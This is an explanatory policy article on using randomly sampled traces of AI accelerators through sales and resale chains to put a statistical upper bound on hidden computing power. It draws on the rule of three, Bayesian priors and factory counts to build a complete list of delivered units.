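# Random-trace auditing of AI chip resale: how sampled chips can bound hidden computing power

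## Why auditors would trace chips, and how chips change hands

Random-trace auditing is a proposed way to check whether anyone is hiding a large number of AI accelerators, the chips that data centres use to train AI models and to run them (inference). Accelerators that inspectors don't know about are called covert compute. The audit can put an upper limit on covert compute but cannot prove that there is none.

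An auditor obtains a list of every accelerator that has left its maker or the firm that packaged it, then draws units from that list at random. The auditor traces each drawn unit through its sales and transfers to its current location, where an inspector checks that a real chip is there and that it is the one drawn. If every trace succeeds, a short formula gives the largest share of delivered units that could still be hidden, at a stated level of confidence.

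### What hidden chips would undo

Suppose two governments agree to cap the size of AI training runs and let inspectors check chips in each other's data centres. A company declares 100,000 accelerators and keeps another 20,000 in an undeclared building. Inspectors could check all 100,000 and find nothing, because the forbidden training happens on the other 20,000. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a paper on verifying rules about AI training, treats the inspected party as a "covert adversary" that will break the rules if it can still appear compliant. An obvious way for such a party to cheat is to buy chips off the books and under-report its total. Shavit's inspections of individual chips are useful only once supply-chain monitoring prevents this.

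Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A verification system catches violations about as well as its weakest part does, because a cheat needs only one way around the system and will pick the least risky one.

Export bans have the same gap. An exporter can refuse to sell to a forbidden customer, but it has much less control over who buys from its customers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study of how the United States could enforce its export controls, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out that once chips leave the exporter's hands, buyers can resell them, move them or combine them into larger clusters, and that diverted chips are hard to track or recover.

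A hidden supply of chips also weakens some proposed treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving states access to the most advanced chips if they accept oversight of AI development. A state that can get those chips secretly has little need for this reward. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, mainly by regulating chips.

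### Why count chips and not something else

Baker and colleagues found chips easier to account for than electricity or algorithms, which an inspectorate could also check for signs of forbidden AI work. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up almost no space.

Buildings look more promising, since infrared satellite images can pick up the heat of a large data centre. But an owner might put the site underground or under water, or disguise it as another kind of facility. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites, none of which need stand out. The record of nuclear inspection is not encouraging either. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, had investigated what turned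 out to be secret facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of them mainly or entirely from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. Nearly all of this evidence comes from states that had not accepted the agency's stronger inspection rules, so it may understate what inspectors can do, but it is still a poor basis for a plan that depends on finding the building.

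AI chips, by contrast, are made in very few places. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training. Belfield notes that each item on the international list of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. By an estimate he cites, AI chips are fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a register of them would not affect ordinary electronics.

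Each chip can also be identified, since makers often burn in a serial number that an inspector can read electronically as well as on the part itself. An H100, the Nvidia accelerator that analysts commonly use as a yardstick, costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's commentary *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Many cheaper chips are a poor substitute, the essay adds, because of delays and memory limits. At that price, most buyers are data-centre operators, and Shavit expects such firms to be able to record and report what they do with their chips.

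The last advantage is that a serious violation takes a lot of chips. Baker and colleagues are concerned with violations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Sampling would be useless if a few dozen chips were enough, but at this scale an audit can miss that many without much harm. Shavit estimates that training a one-trillion-parameter model of the kind he projected in 2023 would take about 4,000 H100s running at full speed for a year, and that a ten-trillion-parameter model would take about 412,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take only ten, which no audit will find. As training methods improve, a given level of capability also needs fewer chips, so a hidden stock that looks harmless at the start of an agreement may not stay harmless.

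Chips differ in speed, so counting them can mislead. Computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. Shavit puts the H100 at 1,000 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists a peak of 312 trillion for the A100, an earlier Nvidia model. On those figures, 10,000 hidden A100s come to roughly 3,100 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter in a large training run.

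### The sales channels

Nvidia designs its accelerators and leaves the manufacturing to others. Avellar and Grunewald map the several routes an accelerator can then take to its end customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy complete machines from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo, HPE or Super Micro. The rest of the trade runs through distributors, only a few of which are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors rarely sell to end customers and normally work through resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world.

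A recipient is any firm or public body that takes possession of a unit, whether it uses the unit or resells it. A unit's resale chain is the sequence of its recipients, and may include just one or half a dozen.

Cloud companies buy accelerators, keep them in their own data centres and rent out time on them, so the person who uses a chip may never come near it. An audit of where chips are therefore traces them only as far as the cloud company. It does not cover who rented the chips or what they used them for.

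Investigators usually lose track of a chip when a distributor sells it to a reseller, or one reseller sells it to another, because many more firms are involved at that point and the paperwork crosses borders. American law gives the original seller little reason to track these later sales. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders bear no responsibility for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. If a transaction shows warning signs, the seller must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers. Foreign resellers are liable under the same rules wherever they are. But to follow a chip once a foreign company owns it, an investigator needs that company's records and perhaps a visit, and may be unable to get either without an agreement between governments. Avellar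 and Grunewald therefore propose checking export documents for a random sample of chips, but only for direct sales.

Official records do not show what chips are in a given data centre today. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs American export controls, has the quantities and end users named in licence applications and export filings, but these only track what firms have shipped over time. The general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs, although one class of approved data centres must.

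Auditors can also lose track of chips higher up the supply chain. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already left. If the allegations are true, the diversion began at a large, well-known server builder, and an auditor who checked only obscure resellers would have been looking in the wrong place.

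### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of checking chip ownership by random sampling goes back to Shavit. Most of his paper concerns records that chips would keep of their own activity, but those records are useless if inspectors do not know which chips exist, so he also proposed a "chip-owner directory". An international group of governments would watch production at the chip plants and then follow the silicon through cutting and packaging. Whoever last held any missing silicon would be responsible for it. When a chip reached its owner, the directory would list its identifier under that owner's name, and the entry would be updated if the owner resold or broke the chip. To test the directory, inspectors would pick chips at random and ask to see them. A matching serial number would show that the owner still had the chip and had not secretly sold it. Shavit's published sample sizes are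 for how many chips an inspector must examine to catch a large training run, and they cannot be used to set a limit on the number of hidden chips.

Baker, working at the same time, asked whether arms control offered precedents. He sketched "diversion detection inspections", in which inspectors pick a random sample of the chip identifiers a facility has reported and the operator shows them the matching chips. An operator could explain a missing chip by saying it shipped the week before, so Baker suggested that sites be required to hold chips for a minimum time before sending them on. A footnote gives a sampling formula. He presented the scheme as a demonstration that methods with a track record in the nuclear field could be adapted, and said explicitly that it was not a policy recommendation.

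His history of nuclear inspection describes how the early system for checking that states were not building weapons concentrated on the facilities they had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A chip audit that samples only from what owners say they own would repeat the mistake. In the example of the company with 20,000 unmentioned accelerators, those chips could appear in a sample drawn from the makers' deliveries but never in one drawn from the company's declaration.

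In September 2024, Belfield described a system that would begin with unique identifiers and a registry, then add a chain of custody (a record of who answers for each chip at each moment) and random audits of that record. He argued that auditors would not have to check every chip or every seller. A data centre fit for the largest training runs needs so many chips that random audits would "probably" be enough to catch evidence of diversion. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because he gives no sample size. Whether random audits would probably be enough depends on the sample size and on the share of all delivered chips that the hidden data centre would take.

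Baker and colleagues proposed the broadest version in 2025. A verifier would check the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using physical inspections and perhaps video cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. Users of small quantities might be exempt. They describe this as less technically demanding than the other methods in the same group, which involve new sensors or sealed server cabinets, but they name chips already in circulation as a difficulty. They give no sample size either. None of these works explains every step from the list of deliveries to a stated limit on how much computing power could be hidden.

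### Hidden chips and hidden use

A party that wants to do forbidden AI work can get the computing power by acquiring hidden chips or by misusing known ones. Baker and colleagues treat detecting each as a separate goal for verification, and random tracing serves only the first. An inspector who finds a sampled chip in the right rack, with the right serial number, learns where it is but not what it computed last month. Tracing would also find nothing wrong if a foreign firm that cannot legally buy accelerators rented them under a false name.

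Hidden use is itself a hard problem. Kimpson and colleagues call undeclared work on declared machines "covert compute". They measured A100s to estimate how much of it an operator could run without pushing an electricity meter's power reading above what honest work might explain. In the worst case, an operator could hide 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) With a schedule designed to match the expected energy use, an operator could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 only under the tightest conditions they considered, which include re-running the declared work under observation.

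The two kinds of cheating can also add up. If a violation needs 10,000 H100-equivalents, a party might hide 5,000 outright and draw the other 5,000 from machines it has declared, and each half might be too small for its own check to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting each check's threshold at half the amount that would matter overall. An auditor who traces chips would then have to aim for a limit of 5,000 hidden H100-equivalents rather than 10,000.

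## How clean traces become a bound on hidden chips

Suppose a smuggling network has hidden 1% of all the accelerators ever delivered. An auditor who draws one unit at random from the full list of deliveries has a 1% chance of picking a hidden one. Otherwise the auditor gets a clean trace, which ends at an inspected chip matching the drawn unit or at proof that the owner destroyed it. One clean trace is very weak evidence, since the network would escape detection 99 times in 100. Three hundred in a row are much better evidence, because the network would have to escape detection on every draw.

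### From one draw to many

Let p be the hidden share, the fraction of delivered units that are covert compute. A single draw misses the hidden units with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, 100 draws all miss about 37% of the time, and 299 draws all miss just under 5% of the time.

An auditor has to run this reasoning backwards, knowing the number of clean traces and wanting to know p. The first step is to choose α (alpha), the chance of being fooled that the parties are willing to accept, usually 5% or 1%. The second is to find the hidden share at which n clean traces in a row would have had exactly that chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and solving for p gives the bound:

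p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 299 clean traces and α at 5%, the bound is 1%. If the true share were larger, the chance of getting 299 clean traces would be less than 5%, so the auditor rules out larger shares at 95% confidence. Any share below 1%, including zero, is still plausible.

To plan an audit, the auditor picks the bound p first, then solves for the number of traces, n = ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

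| Bound on the hidden share | Clean traces at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Shrinking the bound takes many more traces than raising confidence. A bound ten times smaller requires ten times as many traces, while going from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about 50% more and makes the auditor five times less likely to be fooled.

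When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n. At 99% it is about 4.6/n. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in a medical article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular operation go badly wrong, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. With only ten clean results, the rule gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, uses the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can estimate that fewer than 15% of pages have one. After 200 clean pages the bound is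 1.5%, and more clean pages would lower it further but never to zero.

The Clopper–Pearson method, the standard way to calculate binomial limits, gives the same exact formula when there are no failures. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval by default, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit and puts the upper limit at about 3.7/n. After 299 clean traces, that limit is 1.2%, compared with 1% for the one-sided limit, so an agreement between governments should specify which one it uses.

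*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, applied this formula to AI chips. It supposed a stock of 1 million export-controlled chips and asked how many inspections would give 90% confidence that smugglers had taken no more than 10,000 of them. It gave the answer as 229, although the strict figure is 230 because 229 draws leave slightly more than a 10% chance of being fooled. The bound covers only chips hidden at the time of the draw, so it goes out of date. CNAS wanted the same assurance for every six-month period, so it doubled the figure to about 460 inspections a year. Its inspectors would ask registered owners to produce the chosen chips and would not trace them through resale records. The same arithmetic applies to traces if each one ends in an equally clear yes or no.

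The formula also gives the sample size that Belfield left out. If a hidden frontier data centre needs 100,000 chips and makers have delivered 10 million, it holds 1% of them, and 299 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of its chips.

### Shares of chips and numbers of chips

The calculation so far treats every draw as if the list were the same each time. In practice an auditor would not trace the same unit twice. Each clean trace takes an honest unit out of the pool, so the hidden ones make up slightly more of what is left. If the list has N units and K of them are hidden, the exact probability that n draws all miss is

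(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the finite-population, or hypergeometric, form. Every factor after the first is smaller than 1 − K/N, so an auditor who uses the simple formula is always slightly too cautious. The margin depends on the length of the list, as the figures for a 1% bound at 95% confidence show.

| Units on the list | Hidden units at a 1% share | Clean traces needed |
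|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

The exact form reduces the number of traces needed by roughly half the fraction of the list that the auditor traces. An auditor who traces a quarter of the list needs about an eighth fewer traces than the simple formula gives, while one who traces 3% needs almost as many. The exact form is therefore worth using for a single data centre or a small reseller's purchases, but it makes no practical difference for an audit of all the accelerators in the world.

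The table also shows that a 1% bound takes about 300 clean traces for any long list. A draw from a hundred million units is as likely to land on a hidden one as a draw from a million, if the hidden share is the same.

What a cheat can do depends on the number of hidden chips, and 1% of a larger stock is more chips. If n traces from a list of N units all come back clean, the number of hidden units is at most about 3N/n, at 95% confidence. With 299 clean traces, that limit is 10,000 units if makers have delivered 1 million and 100,000 if they have delivered 10 million. Keeping the limit at 10,000 while the stock grows tenfold takes ten times as many traces. An auditor who aims for a limit of 5,000 to allow for hidden use of declared machines needs 598 clean traces from a stock of 1 million and 5,990 from a stock of 10 million.

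In both published calculations for chips, the number of inspections needed rises with the stock of chips. CNAS expected its programme to grow from about 500 inspections a year to about 5,000 when the stock of controlled chips reached 10 million. Shavit estimated that catching a training run of one trillion parameters with 90% probability would take 60 inspected chips a year if the owner has 100,000 chips, and about 6,000 if the stock is 10 million. If chip production keeps rising, an audit programme with a fixed budget will therefore give a weaker guarantee each year, even if all its traces are clean.

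The list that the percentage refers to also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario, claims that the plan would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in sites American auditors can check. To support that figure at 95% confidence by tracing alone, an auditor would need 199 clean traces drawn from a list of all the chips that reached China. But smuggled chips are the least likely to be on such a list, since their paperwork gives another country as the destination. The auditor would have to draw from worldwide deliveries instead. If China had a fifth of the world's chips, 1.5% of its stock would be 0.3% of the world's, and the audit would need 998 clean traces.

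The hidden share of computing power could be larger than the hidden share of units, because a cheat would rather hide the fastest chips. For example, 1% of the units could hold well over 1% of the H100-equivalents. If the auditor selects each unit with probability proportional to its computing power, the same formula limits the hidden share of computing power directly.

### One building or a thousand

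The formula doesn't depend on where the hidden chips are. The auditor samples individual chips, each with the same chance of being drawn, so the odds of drawing a hidden one are the same whether a cheat puts 10,000 of them in one secret data centre or spreads them over a thousand back rooms.

This works only if the auditor draws chips individually. Suppose the records place 1 million chips in 1,000 buildings, with 1,000 chips in each, and 10,000 of the chips are not where the records put them. To save on travel, an inspector picks 30 buildings at random and checks ten chips in each, for 300 checks in all. If each building is missing ten chips, the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding a gap. But if ten buildings are empty and the other 990 are full, the inspector will find a gap only by visiting an empty building, and there is about a 74% chance that none of the 30 is empty. In that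 case all ten checks in a building give the same result, so the 300 checks are worth only about 30 independent ones.

An auditor who checks owners one at a time can miss hidden chips that are spread among many owners. Shavit suggested that several firms might each lend a small share of their chips to a forbidden training run, perhaps because their government forced them to. An auditor checking any one firm would then be looking for a very small share of its chips. He proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from the world's stock of chips, but he thinks this would take so many inspections that it is feasible only for the largest training runs.

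Combining the draws also gives a tighter overall bound than adding up separate limits. Suppose ten countries have equal stocks and the auditor gets 300 clean traces in each. Every country then has a bound of about 1%, and adding the ten limits gives 1% of the world's chips. Treating the same traces as one sample of 3,000 gives 0.1%, which is ten times tighter, because it is very unlikely that all ten countries are at their limits and all ten samples came back clean by luck. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the use of the rule of three in medicine, makes the same point that combining several such limits gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5%.

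### What 95% confidence means

The 95% is the chance that an audit of this design would have found at least one hidden unit if the hidden share were as large as the bound. It is not the chance that the audited party is complying.

An example with 1,000 countries, each audited with 299 traces, shows the difference. In the first version, 900 countries are honest and 100 hide 1% of their chips. All the honest countries pass, and so do about five of the cheats, because each cheat has a 5% chance of escaping. About 0.5% of the 905 countries with a clean audit are therefore cheating. In the second version, only 100 countries are honest and 900 hide 1% of their chips. The 100 honest countries pass along with about 45 cheats, so 31% of the countries with a clean audit are cheating. The audit has the same design and the same confidence in both versions. The results differ because cheating was more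 common to begin with in the second version, and that starting rate can't be calculated from the sampling method.

The bound limits how much a party is likely to have hidden, but it doesn't estimate the amount. A party that hides 0.5% of its chips can get the same report as one that hides none: "less than 1% at 95% confidence". After 299 draws, the chance of a clean result is about 1 in 400 for a party that hides 2% of its chips, 22% for one that hides 0.5%, and 74% for one that hides 0.1%. A careful cheat who knows the sample size will stay well below the bound, so the bound has to be low enough to make hiding that few chips pointless.

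### Starting from suspicion

To calculate the probability that a party is cheating, you need a prior, which is how likely each hidden share seemed before the audit, and Bayes' rule to update it. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every hidden share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean traces, the probability that the hidden share is below some value b is then 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1), where the exponent is one higher than in the audit formula. So 298 clean traces give a 95% probability that the hidden share is below 1%, while under the audit formula 299 give 95% confidence in the same limit. People may confuse the two statements because the numbers are so close.

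But almost nobody believes a uniform prior. It implies an even chance, before the audit, that more than half of all delivered chips are hidden, and it gives no weight to perfect compliance. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice that statisticians also regard as neutral, puts more weight on shares near 0 and near 100%. After 299 clean traces, it gives a 95% limit of about 0.64% instead of 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to base the prior on what one actually knows, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

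Most of what is known about AI chip diversion gives grounds for suspicion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or had gone missing by the end of 2025. Its estimate of the total smuggled to China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000.

Suppose an observer starts out 90% sure that a party is hiding 1% of its chips and 10% sure that it is hiding nothing. As in the second group of countries, 299 clean traces lower the suspicion to 31%. Lowering it to 5% takes 512 traces. If the suspected hidden share is 0.1% instead, 299 clean traces lower the suspicion only from 90% to 87%.

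A clean audit can make an observer who already strongly suspects smuggling doubt the audit itself. Suppose the list has 10 million units, each equal to one H100, and 660,000 of them, Epoch AI's figure, are still hidden. The chance that 299 random draws would miss all the hidden units is about one in 700 million, so the observer would have more reason to suspect faked traces than luck. Suppose the observer initially put the chance of smuggling at 90%, and the chance that smugglers could fake every trace at 1%. After the clean audit, the observer should still think there is about an 8% chance that the chips are hidden. Practically all of that 8% comes from the possibility of faked traces, so another 10,000 clean traces would not reduce it.

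The best argument for stating the official result as a bound with a confidence level is that two governments don't have to agree on how much to suspect each other, which they are unlikely to do. Each government can privately combine the same published count of clean traces with its own prior.

### Fixing the sample size beforehand

The formula (1 − p)^n holds if the auditor commits to n draws and reports the result of every one. It understates the chance of passing if someone can discard a bad result and try again. A party that hides 1% of its chips has a 5% chance of passing one audit of 299 traces. If it can cancel any audit that goes badly by citing a procedural fault, its chance of at least one clean result rises to 40% with ten attempts and to more than half with 14. The report on the clean audit would look the same as a report on an honest country.

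Extending the sample after a failure causes a smaller error of the same kind. An auditor who plans from the start to make 473 draws and accept one failed trace gets the same 1% bound at 95% confidence. But if the auditor planned for 299 clean traces and decides to continue to 473 only after one fails, a party that hides 1% has two ways to pass and will pass 7.6% of the time instead of at most 5%.

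An auditor whose traces have all been clean can keep sampling without raising the risk of reporting a false bound. After 299 clean traces, for example, the auditor can continue to 2,995 and report a smaller bound if the rest are clean too. Suppose a party hides 0.5% of its chips. The auditor's first bound of 1% is true, and the auditor will not report a false one unless nearly 600 draws in a row miss the hidden chips, which has about a 5% chance of happening. Any later false bound would also require those same draws to miss, so the chance of ever reporting a false bound stays at about 5%.

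Stopping early needs more care. Decision Science News simulated the rule of three for true defect rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. A 95% upper limit should be above the true rate about 95% of the time. When the simulated observer stopped halfway to the first defect, almost all the limits were above the true rate, so they were looser than necessary.

A more serious problem is that an inspected party that can see the next draws can stop the audit just before a hidden unit comes up. If 5% of its chips are hidden, the first hidden chip will come up on the 20th draw on average, so the party could typically collect 19 clean traces. Those traces only support an upper bound of about 15% on the hidden share, but a government that wants to claim success may cite the perfect record and leave out the bound. The agreement should therefore set a minimum number of draws in advance and treat any audit that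 falls short as incomplete, regardless of who stopped it or why. It should also specify in advance how to count a trace that nobody can finish, because an auditor who can replace difficult units with easier ones could bias the result.

### The four assumptions

The formula accounts for bad luck in the draw and for nothing else. It also depends on four assumptions that larger samples cannot test.

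The list has to be complete, because the bound applies only to listed units. If 5% of deliveries were missing from the list, all of them could be hidden, and a 1% bound on the rest would mean a limit of about 6% overall. CNAS would build its registry by requiring exporters to report, with owners reporting later sales. Avellar and Grunewald would like a registry to also include re-exports from third countries, but doubt that every government and re-exporter would cooperate.

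Each unit must have the same chance of selection, and nobody should be able to predict or influence which ones are drawn. If hidden units have half the chance of the others, the bound after 299 clean traces is about 2% instead of 1%. Unequal chances are acceptable when the auditor sets them deliberately and corrects for them. CNAS's suggestion to inspect trusted cloud companies less often would need such a correction, because CNAS's figure of 229 assumes that all chips are equally risky.

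The records must be accurate enough that following them leads to the drawn unit or to an obvious gap. Avellar and Grunewald point out that companies can forge documents and hide transactions behind obscure corporate structures. They expect document checks on their own to work only against cheats with low to moderate skill. If the drawn unit were hidden, a good forgery would lead the auditor to a different, legitimate chip, and the trace would look clean.

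Finally, the inspection has to be sound. The inspector at the end of the trace must be able to recognise a wrong chip even if somebody has moved the genuine chip's identifier to a substitute, which Avellar and Grunewald call serial-number swapping.

Auditors can adjust the bound for imperfect records and inspections if they know how often these miss a hidden chip. If a draw that lands on a hidden unit exposes it with probability d, the chance that n draws find nothing is (1 − dp)^n, and the bound becomes about 3/(dn). Shavit's equation has a similar factor for the chance that an inspected chip has kept a usable log of its activity, which is about 95% in his worked figures. If d is 80%, the bound after 299 clean traces rises from 1% to 1.25%, and an auditor would need about 75 more clean traces to bring it back to 1%. But d is very hard to measure when an opponent is trying to lower it, and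 if the opponent can get it down to zero, clean traces put no limit on the hidden share.

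## Listing every delivered unit

An auditor can only draw units that are on the sampling list. If a maker ships 50,000 accelerators and records none of them, the auditor will never select one, no matter how many draws they make.

The auditor therefore needs a separate limit on the number of unlisted units, which comes mostly from counting what the factories made. The total bound adds that limit to the one from the clean traces:

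hidden units ≤ pN + G

As before, p is the sampling bound and N is the length of the list. G is the gap, the largest number of unlisted units consistent with the factory counts. The auditor has to treat all G units as hidden.

### From wafer to customs form

The earliest count comes from the foundry, a plant that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC prints circuits on 12-inch silicon wafers, and each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies (the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing), according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware. The number of wafers started limits the number of chips only loosely, because some dies fail testing. Suppose 1,000 wafers carry 60 dies each. If 85% of the dies work but the foundry reports 80%, 3,000 working dies go unrecorded. To verify the failure rate, inspectors would have to count the rejected dies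 or watch them being destroyed.

While testing the wafer, the foundry usually blows tiny fuses in each die to record an electronic chip ID, which typically encodes the production batch, the wafer and the die's position on it. The Substack writer nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that TSMC must have an archive of these identifiers, which would be a start for a sampling list. The writer infers this from standard industry practice, and TSMC has not confirmed it.

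The same essay asks TSMC to publish a short code computed from the whole archive using a Merkle tree. Changing a single entry would change the code, so if an employee later deleted the records of 5,000 chips to help smugglers, anyone could detect the mismatch. The identifiers could stay secret. The code would not reveal chips left out of the archive from the start, a possibility that nacicankaya considers contrived because it requires secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That is fair for chips made before an agreement, but once an agreement is in force, a government that wants hidden chips has a reason to have them produced secretly.

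Auditors can count accelerators better at packaging than at the wafer stage. Nearly all high-end accelerators go through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, whereas the most advanced wafers also supply Apple and Qualcomm, whose chips an auditor would have to subtract. Packaging is also the first step that produces a complete accelerator, because it joins the die to its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the die on a shared base.

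An auditor can also check a chip maker's deliveries against its purchases from memory suppliers. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in quantity, so a maker that wanted to conceal accelerators would also have to conceal the memory it bought. But the auditor has to know which chips the memory went into. Eight million gigabytes would equip 100,000 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, or about 57,000 of their successor, the H200, which has 141.

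The designer's shipment records contain each unit's shipping date and first recipient. They cover only that designer's products, and the firm whose name is on the chip does not always hold them. Google, for example, buys its accelerators, called TPUs, from Broadcom, which places the orders with TSMC. A list built from the best-known designers' records would also miss dies made for other customers. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, a policy analysis of chip exports to China, reports that cutting-edge dies have been produced directly for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules. Those dies would be in the foundry's records but not in Nvidia's, which is a good reason to start the list at the foundry.

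Server builders, the next companies in the chain, fit the accelerators into machines, often eight to a server or 72 to a rack. Their assembly records can link each chip's identifier to a board and a machine. If a builder received 7,200 accelerators and shipped 99 racks of 72, it should have 72 left over. This check is weak if the builder copied its numbers from the designer's delivery notes.

Customs filings are the weakest source. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* says that the trade codes it uses cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. Filings also miss chips that never cross a border, and can count a chip twice if it crosses two. They are more useful for finding conflicts between trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.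 If the $3.2 billion difference were all eight-chip servers at $280,000 each, a price that Epoch AI cites for one model sold in China, it would equal about 90,000 accelerators, but the customs totals don't show how many of the servers contained accelerators.

### Finding the gap

Suppose inspectors at the packaging plants and warehouses have counted a year's output, and the auditor compares it with the list.

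| Step | Units |
|---|---|
| Units that came off the packaging lines | 1,000,000 |
| Failed final testing and were destroyed in front of inspectors | −20,000 |
| Added to makers' warehouse stock, counted by inspectors | −30,000 |
| Deliveries the auditor should find | 950,000 |
| Deliveries on the list | 940,000 |
| Gap | 10,000 |

With 299 clean traces, up to 1% of the listed units, or 9,400, could be hidden. Adding the 10,000 units missing from the list brings the limit to 19,400, or 2.0% of the 950,000 units that left the makers. Ten times as many clean traces would cut the 9,400 to about 940, but the total would still be 1.2%. Even if the auditor traced every listed unit, the limit would be 10,000 units, or 1.1%. The auditor would therefore do better to look for the 10,000 missing entries than to trace more units.

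Factory counts can also be wrong. If the packaging records imply a gap of 10,000 but their count might be low by 5,000, the auditor should use a gap of 15,000. When two counts disagree, such as when the memory records imply a gap of 14,000 and the packaging records imply 10,000, the cautious choice is the larger gap until someone explains the difference.

When the gap is itself an estimate with a confidence level, adding it to the sampling bound lowers the guaranteed confidence in the total. If each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the auditor can set each limit at 97.5% confidence, which raises the number of clean traces needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 368.

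The delay between making a chip and selling it creates a false gap between production and sales. Epoch AI assumes that a foundry finishes an accelerator's wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new AI computing capacity is now doubling every nine months. If the number of chips grew at the same pace, the wafers finished in any quarter would hold about 19% more chips than the industry sold in that quarter, even if no chips were hidden. Unsold stock also creates a false gap. Nvidia reportedly held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably in the hope of selling them to China. An auditor who compared production with sales without checking Nvidia's stock would have counted all of them as missing.

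Epoch AI makes a rough version of this comparison from public data. It estimates the world supply of wafers, packaging and memory, subtracts the amounts that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would have needed for their chips, and labels the remainder "Other". In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder was about 38% of the high-bandwidth memory supply, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect. But the remainder also includes unused capacity, other designers' chips and errors in the model, and Epoch AI treats it as a sign of direction rather than a precise figure.

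Public wafer estimates are far too imprecise for an audit. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer to estimate 244,000 wafers of TSMC's 3-nanometre generation for early 2025. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated 215,000. At 40 accelerator dies per wafer, the difference would be more than a million dies. Most of those wafers may have been unrelated to AI, but only the foundry's records could settle this.

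### One row for each accelerator

Every accelerator should have exactly one row on the list, but firms differ in what they count as one unit. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so Epoch AI treats the figure as 3 million accelerators. An auditor who compared the 6 million figure with a list of 3 million packages would wrongly conclude that 3 million chips were missing. The simplest rule is to give each package one row and enter both die identifiers in it.

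Boards and servers raise the opposite problem, because one serial number can cover several accelerators. If the list had one row per server, 299 clean traces would limit only the share of missing servers, and an inspector who found the right machine might not notice that six of its eight accelerators were missing. Each row should list one accelerator and note the board and machine that hold it.

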